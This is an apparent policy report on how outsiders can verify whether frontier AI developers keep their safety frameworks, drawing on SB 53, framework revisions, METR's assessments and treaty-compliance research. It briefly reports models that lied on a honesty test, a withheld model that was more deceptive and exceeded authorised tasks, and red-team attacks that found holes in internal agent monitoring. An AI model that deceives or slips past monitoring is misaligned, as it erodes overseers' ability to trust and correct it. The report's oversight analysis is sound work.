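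On the strict measure, companies were silent about 70% of the commitments they weakened and 52% of those they strengthened. On the lenient measure, the figures were 33% and 30%. Companies therefore left out both kinds of change about equally often, but were more likely to mention a weakened commitment without explaining how it had changed. For instance, Google DeepMind had set one threshold at AI progress "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x)" from the rates of 2020–2024. It removed the number and announced that it had "sharpened" its definitions. Zhu finds the pattern consistent with decoupling but does not infer intent, since changelog writers may simply be keen on what they have added.

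The percentages make the coding look more certain than it is. Anthropic's Claude models did the first pass and all the reliability checks. Zhu, who wrote the coding rules, settled the disputed cases and was the only person who coded anything. Repeated runs agreed closely on which changes were material, with a Krippendorff's alpha (a relative of kappa) of 0.92 to 0.94. But when two other Claude models coded a sample, their alpha against the final codes for announcement was about 0.6, below the usual minimum of 0.667 for even tentative conclusions. Reviewing the disputed cases lowered the lenient rate from 53% to 30%, but the strict rate only from 67% to 64%. The strict rate is therefore safer to quote, though it drops to 49% when counted by document section instead of by commitment.

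Zhu concludes that the law requires the wrong document, because a justification explains why a framework changed without identifying what changed. A longer explanation doesn't solve this. Anthropic's account of version 3.0 ran to about 14,000 words but, on the strict measure, did not disclose 58 of 86 material changes. Zhu recommends requiring developers to list every material change with its direction. Anthropic partly does this by publishing redlines, copies with every edit marked, for most of its revisions. In the one redlined revision that Zhu traced, the redline showed all five material changes, but the prose accounts published with it did not disclose two of them.

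### A campaign group's log

The Midas Project, a campaign group that wants stricter rules for AI companies, runs a public tracker called Watchtower. It records edits to companies' policies, including unannounced ones, and cases in which the group believes a company broke its policy. The group does not calculate a rate or test whether two people would record the same edits. It also has a reason to select the worst cases, so the number of entries is not a reliable measure of how often companies weaken their policies. Individual entries are still useful because anyone with the old and new documents can check them.

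One of its cases shows how such a log and a comparison of versions can complement each other. *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, Gallagher's article on the group's findings, reports that xAI's August 2025 framework barred the release of any model that lied more than half the time on a test called MASK. A week later, xAI released a coding model that lied 71.9% of the time, arguing that the threshold did not apply to coding models. Zhu found that by June 2026 xAI had replaced the number with a general statement about acceptable risk, without publishing an explanation.

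### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023 and committed to "pause the scaling" of its models, or delay releasing them, whenever its safety procedures fell behind. In October 2024, version 2.0 allowed two executives to approve interim measures that gave the same level of assurance if the required safeguards were not ready. Zhu found no mention of this change in Anthropic's account. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards.

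Version 3.0 replaced that commitment in February 2026. Anthropic now separates its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, and writes of the recommendations that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) keeps this structure. The company promises to delay a highly capable model as needed if it has clear evidence that no competitor is close behind, or if it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. It also took on new duties, including reporting on the risks of its models every three to six months and keeping a public list of safety goals.

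Anthropic's stated reason is that a company pausing alone may let developers with weaker protections set the pace. Gallagher reports a second reason from Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy. Karnofsky thought the old version put staff under "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", because admitting a capability could force a ruinous slowdown. He did not believe that Anthropic had made unreasonable judgements as a result.

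Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely believe it broke its commitments. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, the person who led the rewrite answered that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy and had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones. The writer accepted that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself. A commenter on the same post at LessWrong replied that Anthropic employees had never described the commitment as conditional on what other companies did. Before the rewrite, a commenter on *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Long-Term Benefit* had already argued that the policy did not strictly require a pause.

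Anthropic probably did reserve the right to make this change. The critics' complaint still has force, because people wanted a promise to pause mainly for when competitors carried on, and Anthropic withdrew it in that situation.

Since then, Anthropic has repeatedly revised its threshold for AI that dramatically speeds up AI research. If a model crosses the threshold, Anthropic must get an outside review of any heavily redacted risk report on that model. In April 2026, Anthropic explained that it meant a doubling in the rate of AI progress, not in researchers' productivity. Version 3.4, which took effect on July 8, added that the threshold would not be crossed if progress were steady or slowing, even if AI tools were making it much faster than it would otherwise be.

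Later events make it less likely that these revisions were an attempt to avoid the threshold, although they look like one. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes a securities filing of November 10 in which Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. A company determined never to cross the threshold would be unlikely to announce this. The timing is still open to question, because the evaluation organisation METR, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers the August report, judged it plausible that the company's models had crossed their early warning threshold by mid-July. Applying the June wording to the July models would show whether the revision delayed the announcement.

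Anthropic may change its framework again. IT之家's *Anthropic警示：AI递归自我改进近在眼前* (2026) reports that in early November the company was considering an amendment to keep frontier model development under human control. Later that month it announced that it would wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help build future ones, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026). In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, chief executive Amodei (2026) described the company's recent voluntary steps as ones it hopes "to formalize over time". Someone who tracks only the framework will miss promises like these until Anthropic writes them into it.

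### OpenAI's second version

OpenAI issued its Preparedness Framework as a "Beta" in December 2023 and replaced it with version 2 in April 2025. In the Beta, OpenAI promised to "continue to enable external research and government access" when it released models. In version 2, the only related clause leaves third-party evaluation to OpenAI's discretion, and Zhu found no mention of the change in the changelog's 12 items.

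OpenAI also stated in a new footnote that models fine-tuned or compressed from a less dangerous model ordinarily need no additional safeguards. The changelog omits this too. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, objected at the time that the company had backed away from testing fine-tuned models without saying so. He thought removing a commitment was better than keeping it and ignoring it, but he wanted OpenAI to be open about the removal.

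OpenAI did announce what may be the most important change, which allows it to relax its safeguards if another developer releases a system with dangerous capabilities and no comparable protection. It reasoned that such a release would raise the risk to everyone and limit what its own safeguards could achieve. It promised to publicly acknowledge any such change and to remain more protective than the other developer. Anthropic gave similar reasoning ten months later. Both companies face the same objection, that their promises now depend partly on what their competitors do.

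As of September 2026, Zhu had found no later version of the Preparedness Framework apart from a copy with typographical corrections. OpenAI had published a separate Frontier Governance Framework in May. The wording of version 2 later led to a dispute about whether GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, needed safeguards it did not have.

### What a weaker text may mean

A company may weaken a commitment because it has learned that the commitment was a bad one, because it wants to escape a promise that has become burdensome, or because its lawyers have warned that a precise promise is easy to break. The same edit can fit all three explanations. In 2024 Anthropic disclosed that it had finished a round of tests three days after its three-month deadline. It then extended the interval to six months, explaining that the shorter one led to rushed tests. That explanation is sensible, but the company was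 also relaxing a rule it had just broken.

If Anthropic was learning from experience, its records from before the missed deadline should contain complaints about rushed tests, and the later tests should be better. Anthropic had admitted that some tests lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities, so an evaluator can check whether later tests used them. A company that learns from experience should also tighten some rules, since the old ones are unlikely to have erred only by being too strict.

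An evaluator can test for a broken promise by applying the old text to the decisions the company made after the change. If the old text would have blocked a release that went ahead a month later, the company needs a much better explanation than if the old text would have led to the same decisions. Internal messages about the launch date would be stronger evidence, but only an insider or a prosecutor is likely to see them.

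If a developer rewrites its framework out of legal caution, its conduct should stay mostly the same. If lawyers removed a number from the framework to reduce the company's liability, engineers would probably keep using it, and it might still appear in an internal manual. If the engineers also stopped using it, the lawyers' advice would not fully explain the change. Checking this requires test records, because comparing texts can't show whether engineers still use the number.

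### Do binding frameworks invite weaker promises?

Gallagher argues that SB 53 has already led Anthropic to promise less where the law applies. Shortly before the law took effect, the company published a Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy it. Gallagher describes this framework as much thinner than Anthropic's voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy, with tiers of risk but no binding safeguards attached to them. On this view, the framework contains little that can be enforced, since the detailed promises are in the voluntary policy. An auditor who checked only the framework would probably find that Anthropic complied.

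Anthropic gives a different reason for having two documents. It wants to keep its voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy focused on the most severe risks and to address legal duties separately where they differ. It still changed a threshold in the compliance framework in July 2026 to match version 3.4 of the voluntary policy. Outsiders can't check the effect of this change because the company has withdrawn the three earlier texts and left only its own summary of the changes.

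Microsoft provides clearer evidence that a legal minimum can lead a developer to weaken a voluntary promise. In February 2026, it changed its promise to discuss improvements to its framework from every six months to at least every twelve. Microsoft wrote in its changelog that it made the change to align with "regulatory obligations", and twelve months is the longest interval the EU Code allows between framework assessments.

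Other evidence counts against blaming the law for most of the weakening. OpenAI rewrote its framework months before California enacted SB 53. In Zhu's sample, 78% of changes to existing commitments in versions published before 2026 weakened them, compared with 72% in later versions. The companies in the two periods differ, so this comparison cannot show that the law helped, but it gives no sign that weakening became more common. Two days before SB 53 took effect, xAI published a version that strengthened three commitments, added five and weakened only one. It then weakened or removed 24 commitments the following June.

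Anthropic's withdrawal of its promise to pause is also poor evidence for the argument, although Gallagher presents the two together. The promise was in the company's voluntary policy, and the company had already written a separate document for SB 53. Competition explains the withdrawal better than fear of the Attorney General does.

A better test would track a single promise in both of a company's documents. Suppose Anthropic kept an exact number in its voluntary policy but used a vaguer phrase in its compliance framework. Competition and new scientific evidence would affect both documents, so they could not easily explain the difference, and legal risk would be the more likely cause. If the number disappeared from both at once, the law would be much less likely to be the cause.

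## Measuring what developers do internally

Outsiders rarely see a developer's test records, but they can see some of its decisions, and insiders can provide evidence of others. The most informative decisions are those that require the company to give up money, time or customers. Careful and careless developers can both publish a framework, because doing so requires little sacrifice, but a careless developer would seldom hold back a finished model for two months unless it had some other reason.

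### What a safeguard costs

The cost of a decision is what the company gave up compared with what it would otherwise have done, and this can be much less than it appears. Suppose a developer expects a new model to earn $40 million a week and postpones the launch by four weeks for extra safety tests. The company could announce the delay in the same words whatever the tests cost. If the model was otherwise ready, the tests cost about $160 million. If engineers needed three of those weeks to fix crashes anyway, the tests cost $40 million. If the company had too few chips to serve the model during those four weeks, the tests cost nothing.

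Each kind of costly conduct in the table therefore has a cheap imitation, and usually only insiders can tell them apart.

| Conduct | What it suggests | Who can see it | How a company could stage it |
|---|---|---|---|
| It delays or cancels a release | Test results can override a launch date | The public sees the announcement; staff know the original date and the state of the model | Blame safety for a model that was late or disappointing |
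| It pauses training or internal use | Precautions apply before release | Staff, and assessors with usage logs | Pause one project and continue the work under another name |
| It gives time and computing power to testing | The company forgoes capacity it could sell or use for research | Finance and infrastructure staff | Relabel ordinary quality control as safety work |
| Safety staff can stop a launch | Someone without a sales target can have the last word | People in the launch meeting | Give the power to someone who will never use it |
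| It keeps a safeguard after a rival drops its own | The company has a reason beyond matching its competitors | Customers and outside testers, in part | Keep the visible filter and loosen its settings |

It is hard to judge whether a safety team can actually stop a launch, because a good team may rarely need to. If the head of safety has never used a veto, every model may have passed its safety checks, or she may have learned not to try. An evaluator can ask which launches safety staff objected to in writing, what managers did next, and whether the objectors had the same jobs a year later. Safety staff can be wrong, so one launch that went ahead over an objection proves little, but a dozen such launches, with none ever stopped, would strongly suggest that the team cannot stop a launch.

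The test is cleaner when a competitor releases a similar model without a costly safeguard and starts to win customers, because the developer is then clearly under pressure to do the same. OpenAI's framework allows the company to relax safeguards in that situation if it publicly acknowledges doing so. If outside testers found a weaker safeguard and no acknowledgement, they would have good evidence that OpenAI had broken its promise. If OpenAI kept the safeguard, they would still have to find out why, because the reason might be a large customer's contract rather than the framework.

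### OpenAI's slower releases

OpenAI slowed down, or came under pressure to, several times in 2026. The explanations differ.

In June, Stan (2026) reported in *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model’s release* that the Trump administration had asked the company to stagger the release of GPT-5.6 customer by customer because of security concerns. None of the state laws or voluntary pledges gave the administration that power. A slower release in response would be evidence of the government's informal influence, but very little evidence of whether OpenAI follows its own framework.

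On August 18, about a month after disclosing the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI announced a broader slowdown. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that the company had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, OpenAI cited the breach and preliminary evidence that a forthcoming model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability in its Preparedness Framework. OpenAI later said that pausing had hurt its competitive position, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an ai-today.org article.

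The mention of the Critical threshold suggests that the company's own policy mattered, since no law contains that threshold. But *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported the same day that OpenAI was revising the framework. An evaluator should save the August text and check whether the provisions behind the pause remain in the new version. The breach also gave OpenAI reasons to fear lawsuits and bad publicity, and the company would probably have had to act even without a framework.

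A shortage of computing power may have reduced what OpenAI gave up by pausing. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that by September 11, OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra and stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT tier to preserve capacity. A company that is short of chips loses less by stopping a training run if it can use those chips to serve customers. The same shortage makes OpenAI's decision to add new monitoring more impressive. Constantin put the monitoring's computing overhead at about 20%, which is a lot for a company that is turning customers away. Records of which teams used the chips before and after August 18 would show how much of the freed capacity went to safety.

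The clearest case came on September 28, when OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. The model had fallen short of company standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends (Reuters, 2026, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*). The Wall Street Journal had reported that it was more deceptive and had trouble staying within authorised tasks. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that it "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). The model had become more persistent at completing tasks, and the company had to weigh this against unauthorised behaviour. Customers pay for persistence, so OpenAI gave up something valuable by holding the model back.

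SB 53 is a poor explanation for this decision. The law sets no limit on how deceptive a model may be, and it would have required OpenAI to hold the model back only if the company's published framework did. Concern about liability is more plausible, because California had served its subpoena that month. Concern about reputation is also plausible, because the news came a day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump, and a company that had just held back a model could argue more convincingly for self-regulation. But the Journal broke the story before OpenAI commented, which is slight evidence against a publicity motive.

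The company's own standard is probably the best immediate explanation, with the summer's incidents making it harder to ignore. This explanation would be more convincing if OpenAI had written the standard before seeing the results and had not already sold a model with similar results. The commercial cost was also limited, because GPT-6 Astra was already on the market and GPT-6.2 Astra followed in November, according to Mowshowitz's *AI #195* (2026). An evaluator would want to know whether GPT-6.2 passed the same tests that GPT-6.1 had failed or whether OpenAI had changed the tests.

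In November OpenAI stated more generally, in *Managing frontier AI risk*, that stricter requirements were slowing its releases. It described isolating models during research, testing their alignment and monitoring them closely when staff use them, and adding protections against misuse before customers get access. A company could easily say this whether or not it were true, but it could support the claim with three dates for each model: when training ended, when most employees gained access, and when customers did. If safety requirements are slowing releases, the time between training and release should have grown after OpenAI introduced them, and safety tests should account for the extra time.

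Employees may use a model throughout the wait before its release, including to build its successor, so a longer wait does not necessarily make anyone safer. The Hugging Face breach involved a model that OpenAI had not released. A delay in internal use is therefore a separate indicator. To check Anthropic's promised 14-day wait, an evaluator would start with the date its research staff gained access to the model.

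### Anthropic's declared threshold

Anthropic declared on November 10 that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. The declaration was in an amended S-1, the document an American company files before it sells shares to the public. The threshold is met if the company either observes or expects the doubling, and Anthropic relied on expectation "rather than on what we have observed from current models".

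Admitting that a threshold has been met goes against a developer's interests only if the admission has consequences. In 2023, such an admission could have obliged Anthropic to stop scaling. It now leads only to an outside review of heavily redacted risk reports, so it is weaker evidence of self-restraint than it would have been then. Investors may even have welcomed it as a sign that the company's products would improve faster.

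Liability probably best explains when and where Anthropic made the declaration. Under American securities law, investors can sue over misleading statements or omissions in an S-1. Five days before the declaration, METR published an estimate that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. Ajeya Cotra of METR then wrote that the threshold seemed to have been crossed already, as Mowshowitz (2026) noted in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Staying silent in the S-1 would have been risky. SB 53 also forbids misleading statements about compliance with a framework, but its maximum penalty is $1 million, and an investors' lawsuit could cost far more.

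Liability is only part of the explanation, because without the company's own policy there would have been no threshold to declare and no public promise for METR to compare with its findings. The voluntary policy seems to have worked by giving outsiders a question to ask the company, and securities law gave the company a reason to answer.

### Routes to inside evidence

Company statements leave most of these questions unanswered. An evaluator can look for answers in confidential filings, interviews, whistleblower disclosures and subpoenaed documents, or rely on an outside assessor whom the company has given access.

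The summaries on internal use that large developers send to California are confidential, so developers have one less excuse to be vague. The summaries are much more useful if they include dates and counts. An official can't do much with the statement that a company "paused internal use when appropriate", but could check the access logs if the summary gave the pause's start and end dates.

Interviews can reveal why people made a decision, which logs often omit, but they are less reliable for quantities. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in informal Slack polls, Anthropic's staff estimated on average that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence and estimated that the company's rate of improvement had about doubled. Both figures could be right, because an engineer who sets up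 an experiment in an afternoon still has to wait for the training run. Interviewers will usually learn more by asking what happened the last time a model failed a test than by asking how seriously the company takes safety.

Whistleblowers can disclose conduct that managers want to hide. SB 53 protects employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents if they report a violation, or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, to the Attorney General or federal authorities. It also requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. Winshell (2025) reported in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments narrowed who qualifies and weakened the safeguards critics had wanted. A data-centre engineer who notices that the company has switched off its monitoring, for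 example, may not be covered. California's general whistleblower law protects employees who report suspected lawbreaking, but much dangerous conduct at an AI developer may be legal. A lack of whistleblowers is therefore poor evidence that nothing is wrong.

Officials can subpoena a company's records even if the company won't volunteer them and no employee will come forward. California has subpoenaed OpenAI, and Mowshowitz supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's proposal that Congress subpoena Anthropic. Subpoenas work best when officials know which records exist, and outside assessors can help identify them even when they can't publish the records.

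### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's work on Anthropic's August 2026 risk report shows that an outside assessor can find a lot, though the public may not see all of it. METR reviewed the report's section on automated research and published a companion study of how much AI was speeding up the company's work. METR put the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff on this from August 12 to October 29 and held about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

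METR's team read a private version of the risk report and saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, figures on training and computing power, and data on staffing and AI use. Anthropic could refuse individual requests, but Brinsa recounts that METR got more access than it expected. METR did not ask to try the unreleased models itself, so it relied on Anthropic's measurements of them.

METR mainly criticized the public report's wording that AI had significantly sped up Anthropic's research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Anthropic was less definite in the private version, which gave a central estimate just below two. It thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been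 more informative than "less than two".

The public sentence was defensible as arithmetic, since 1.97 is less than 2, but nobody can measure the rate of AI progress precisely enough to tell 1.97 from a doubling, which was the company's threshold. Readers of the public version could conclude that Anthropic was still below the threshold, while readers of the private version knew that it might have crossed it. METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, so the company had understated the pace of progress rather than the risk.

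METR's estimate was rough. Most of the team thought that by October Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but they would not have been surprised by a figure of 1.3 or 3. The benchmark data gave 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable assumptions gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers lowered the estimate to 1.4. The published benchmarks alone are therefore consistent with anything from a slight acceleration to nearly a tripling, and METR relied partly on evidence it could not publish.

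Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company removed most of the evidence the team had found most informative, to protect "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could still publish its highest-level conclusions and say where redactions mattered. The report included a table of the important evidence METR could and could not discuss, which would help an official draft a subpoena. Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's responsible scaling officer, acknowledged that the redactions made the work harder to check.

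The number of redactions is a misleading measure of openness. About two weeks earlier, METR had published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), a lighter review of another section of the same risk report. It relied only on the company's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review. It redacted nothing, but the reviewers had seen much less that the company would want to hide.

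An assessor can also accept a company's conclusion but reject its argument. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the February risk report, in which Anthropic argued that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR agreed, but mainly because of evidence that had appeared since the model's release. It found that Anthropic had relied on a small staff survey and had counted one missing answer as a no. Recording only that METR "agreed" would miss that Anthropic had not proved its case. The review also lets a later evaluator check whether Anthropic improved its surveys as METR had recommended.

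Testing a safeguard directly reduces reliance on company documents. One METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its internal AI agents, and in October METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, did the same at OpenAI. METR's *Updates* records that both exercises found new vulnerabilities. How quickly the companies fixed these would be a good indicator of whether they give up other work for safety, because repairs take up engineers' time and few customers would notice if nobody made them.

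Anthropic has since promised assessors better terms. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a METR team. Six METR employees have Anthropic laptops, office space and internal tools, according to *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026). Anthropic gave up any veto over what the team publishes and limited redactions to narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data and model architectures. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified. Anthropic compared the arrangement to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, but a bank can't choose its regulator or end the examinations.

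No law discussed here required Anthropic to provide this access. The company pointed to its own commitment in September and to a White House accord in which developers pledged to work with outside evaluators. Commitments like these, backed by reputation, best explain the access. Future incidents will test Anthropic's commitment, which will look stronger if METR's next assessment is much more damaging and the six employees keep their laptops.

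### What developers could report about internal use

METR chose its own questions, but a regulator that wants comparable answers from every developer needs a standard list. Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues (2026) propose one in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* They point out that SB 53 and the EU Code both require some reporting on internal use without specifying what it should contain. Their list covers models that staff use for privileged tasks, such as AI research, safety tests or maintaining the company's infrastructure, even if customers can use the same models. A definition limited to unreleased models would miss many of these.

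Their questions fall under four headings. The table gives an example from each, with a record an assessor could request to check the answer.

| Heading | Example of a question | Record to check |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | What share of the computing power for running models internally goes to these models? | Usage logs for the previous month |
| Usage | What proportion of changes to the training process does a human expert review, and how? | The history of changes, with reviewers and times |
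| Safeguards | How has the company tested whether a model can fool its monitoring? | Test results and the list of repairs |
| Governance | Which uses does the company prohibit, and who has access? | Access lists and records of blocked requests |

A company could easily give some answers that are true but misleading. For example, it could report that experts reviewed every change even if one engineer had approved 400 of them in an afternoon. A reader could see this from the timestamps in the change history, but not from a summary.

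In their "trust but verify" approach, Ziosi and her co-authors assign the checking to government bodies. They argue in their Carnegie report that California's early decisions will shape the system for years. The state has to decide which companies to cover, how detailed frameworks should be and how to sort incident reports. They also want the state to prepare for AI that fully automates AI research.

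Verification needs experts who do not depend on the companies, but few people have the necessary knowledge. For example, one member of the Carnegie report's writing group has since joined Anthropic, another has joined California's Office of Emergency Services, and an adviser has moved to OpenAI. Such moves can bring expertise into government, but an assessor who hopes to work for a developer has a reason to be lenient. Anthropic says evaluators should not hold equity in the company they assess. A waiting period before they could take a job there would address the incentive to be lenient in hope of being hired.

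### The case against wider access

Developers have good reason to be cautious about security, because each person who receives a secret is another target for thieves. In August METR (2026) disclosed that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models in March, and that in May other attackers had systematically probed its systems and tried to reach internal data. METR believes the attackers obtained nothing sensitive, but it considered the incidents near-misses and increased its spending on security. An assessor with evidence from several developers would be an especially attractive target. In a pilot, for example, METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* examined AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI.

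A company can keep the evidence on its own premises and equipment, as Anthropic does with its laptops. This reduces the risk of theft, but it also lets the company see which files the assessors open. Assessors could reasonably ask for a separate place to keep their notes and drafts.

The objection about trade secrets applies most strongly to publishing the information. Charnock and colleagues accept that figures on computing power could reveal a company's strategy, and that news of a large shift to internal use might push competitors to speed up their own research. They suggest publishing broad summaries, delaying some details, and giving the rest to regulators or to assessors bound by confidentiality agreements. They concede that these measures can't remove the risk that a regulator finds a practice alarming. That risk gives the company reason to worry, but it is hardly a reason to withhold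 the information from the regulator.

Hadfield (2026), in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, answers the trade-secret objection by comparing disclosure with tax returns, which show governments commercial details that they don't publish. She proposes a national register in which developers would confidentially disclose the size of their most advanced models, the data and computing power used to train them, the tests they have run and the risks they know about. Incomplete or fraudulent entries would carry penalties, and business customers would have to check that a model was registered before using it. The proposal targets developers that want to deploy a model in the country, so it would need a further provision to cover models that only their developers use.

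A confidential register would let officials compare developers, but the public would have to trust the officials. Anthropic's redactions similarly leave readers having to trust METR's judgement of evidence they can't see. If that evidence would help other developers accelerate, publishing it could add to the danger METR was trying to measure. Officials or a second assessor could read the redacted material and say publicly whether it supports METR's conclusion. Readers would then not have to rely on METR alone, and the details would stay secret.

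Cost is the weakest objection for companies of this size. METR's staff spent a total of about 27 working weeks on the Anthropic study, roughly half a year of one person's time, not counting any time Anthropic's employees gave. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that some benchmarks are expensive and hard to run reliably. They suggest reporting scores after each major internal update or every 90 days, whichever comes first, and note that developers already run similar tests when they release a model.

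## Separating the effect of a rule from other causes

An evaluator who had every log and memo from inside a developer still could not tell what the company would have done without the rule. Political scientists have argued about this problem with treaties for more than thirty years. Treaties resemble AI rules in that they have few parties, the parties help write the rules they accept, and most of them seem to comply.

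### When nearly everyone complies

Chayes and Chayes (1993), in *On Compliance*, argued that states tend to keep the treaties they sign. Officials don't have time to keep reassessing whether a treaty is worth following, so they follow it by default. Government departments run on routines, and anyone who proposes an outright violation must work hard to persuade others. States also don't have to sign treaties that conflict with their interests. When they do fall short, it is often not because they decided that cheating would benefit them.

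Chayes and Chayes did not present this tendency as a measured fact. They quoted the lawyer Louis Henkin's remark that "almost all nations observe almost all principles of international law", and pointed out that nobody seemed to have produced evidence for it. Such evidence would be hard to produce, because a researcher would have to settle questions such as how to weigh Iraq's respect for the borders of Turkey, Jordan and Saudi Arabia against its invasions of Iran and Kuwait. They also knew that a treaty can fail even when its members comply. Members of the international whaling convention fully obeyed its quotas, but the whale population crashed because the quotas were too high.

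In *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) accepted that compliance with treaties was high but thought this proved little, because most treaties ask states for only modest departures from what they would have done anyway. They gave the analogy of a school board member who wants to know whether orchestras need rehearsals. She attends fifteen concerts in her own district, which has cut rehearsals by 75%, and fifteen in a district that has not cut them. The orchestras make equally few mistakes, so she concludes that rehearsals are useless, overlooking that an orchestra short of practice will choose easier pieces.

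Frontier developers write their own safety frameworks, so they can choose commitments they would have met anyway. For treaties, Downs and his co-authors examined "depth", meaning how far a treaty requires states to depart from what they would have done without it.

Deeper rules also need more enforcement. Downs and colleagues modelled two countries that each charge tariffs of 100% and agree to lower them. As the agreed cut gets larger, the gain from cheating grows faster than the gain from cooperating. In their example, two periods of retaliation are enough to deter cheating on a 5% cut, but even permanent retaliation can't sustain a cut of more than about 37%. By the same reasoning, full compliance with SB 53 without any fines would not show that its penalties could sustain a more demanding standard.

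Suppose developers run a pathogen test on 85% of their new models before a law requires it, and on 90% a year later. If the rate would not have fallen without the law, the law added at most 5 percentage points. If the rate was already rising by three points a year, it would have reached 88% anyway, and the law added two. But if competition would have pushed the rate down to 70%, the law added 20. Downs and colleagues suggested estimating what would have happened without a treaty from either the situation when it was signed or the earlier trend, and admitted that both estimates are crude.

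A rule can also have a large effect when most parties break it. Suppose a stricter law requires developers to test models with real novices in a laboratory, and the share of models tested this way rises from 5% to 40%. Most models would still violate the law, but it could account for up to the full increase of 35 percentage points. Hafner-Burton, Victor and Lupu (2011), in *Political Science Research on International Law*, note that some of the most effective legal institutions have very low formal compliance.

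### Do treaties constrain or screen?

The best-known attempt to settle the dispute with data concerns Article VIII of the International Monetary Fund's founding treaty. Countries that accept it promise, among other things, not to restrict access to the foreign currency people need for ordinary international payments, such as those for imports. In data on up to 133 countries from 1967 to 1997, countries that had accepted Article VIII restricted payments in 26% of the years observed, compared with 76% for countries that had not. Someone who compared only these figures would attribute the full difference of 50 percentage points to Article VIII.

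von Stein (2005), in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, showed why that would be a mistake. Among countries that eventually signed, the share with restrictions fell sharply, from 70% to 31%, beginning about four years before they signed. The IMF encouraged this order of events, because it preferred countries to remove their restrictions first and sign afterwards. Comparing signatories with the rest is therefore like testing a drug by letting people choose whether to take it. Any later difference in health may come from the drug or from whatever led people to choose it. High compliance that arises in this way is a selection effect.

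Researchers can allow for some of the reasons countries sign, such as their wealth or trade, but they can't directly measure others, such as a government's commitment to sound economic policy. Von Stein built a statistical model to account for these unmeasured reasons. She concluded that the legal commitment did little to constrain states beyond the effect of the reasons that led them to sign.

Von Stein was criticizing an earlier study by Beth Simmons, which had found that signing made a country up to 27 percentage points less likely to impose restrictions. In *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, Simmons and Hopkins (2005) put von Stein's estimate at 13 points and replied that a treaty can both screen and constrain. A government may sign because it intends to comply, later face an unexpected crisis, and keep its promise only because breaking it would damage its reputation.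 They also argued that compliance before signing may be part of the treaty's effect, since a government that wants to sign has a reason to prepare.

They then showed that most of the gap between 27 and 13 came from other technical choices, such as how each model handled the time since a country's last restriction. Correcting for selection alone lowered one estimate by only 3.5 points, from 16.4 to 12.9.

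Simmons and Hopkins preferred matching. For each country that signed, they looked for a non-signatory with the same record of restrictions over the previous four years and similar trade, national income and other characteristics. In the year after signing, signatories were 24.2 percentage points less likely to restrict payments than the matched countries. The 95% confidence interval ran from 3.9 to 43.1, so the effect could have been small or very large.

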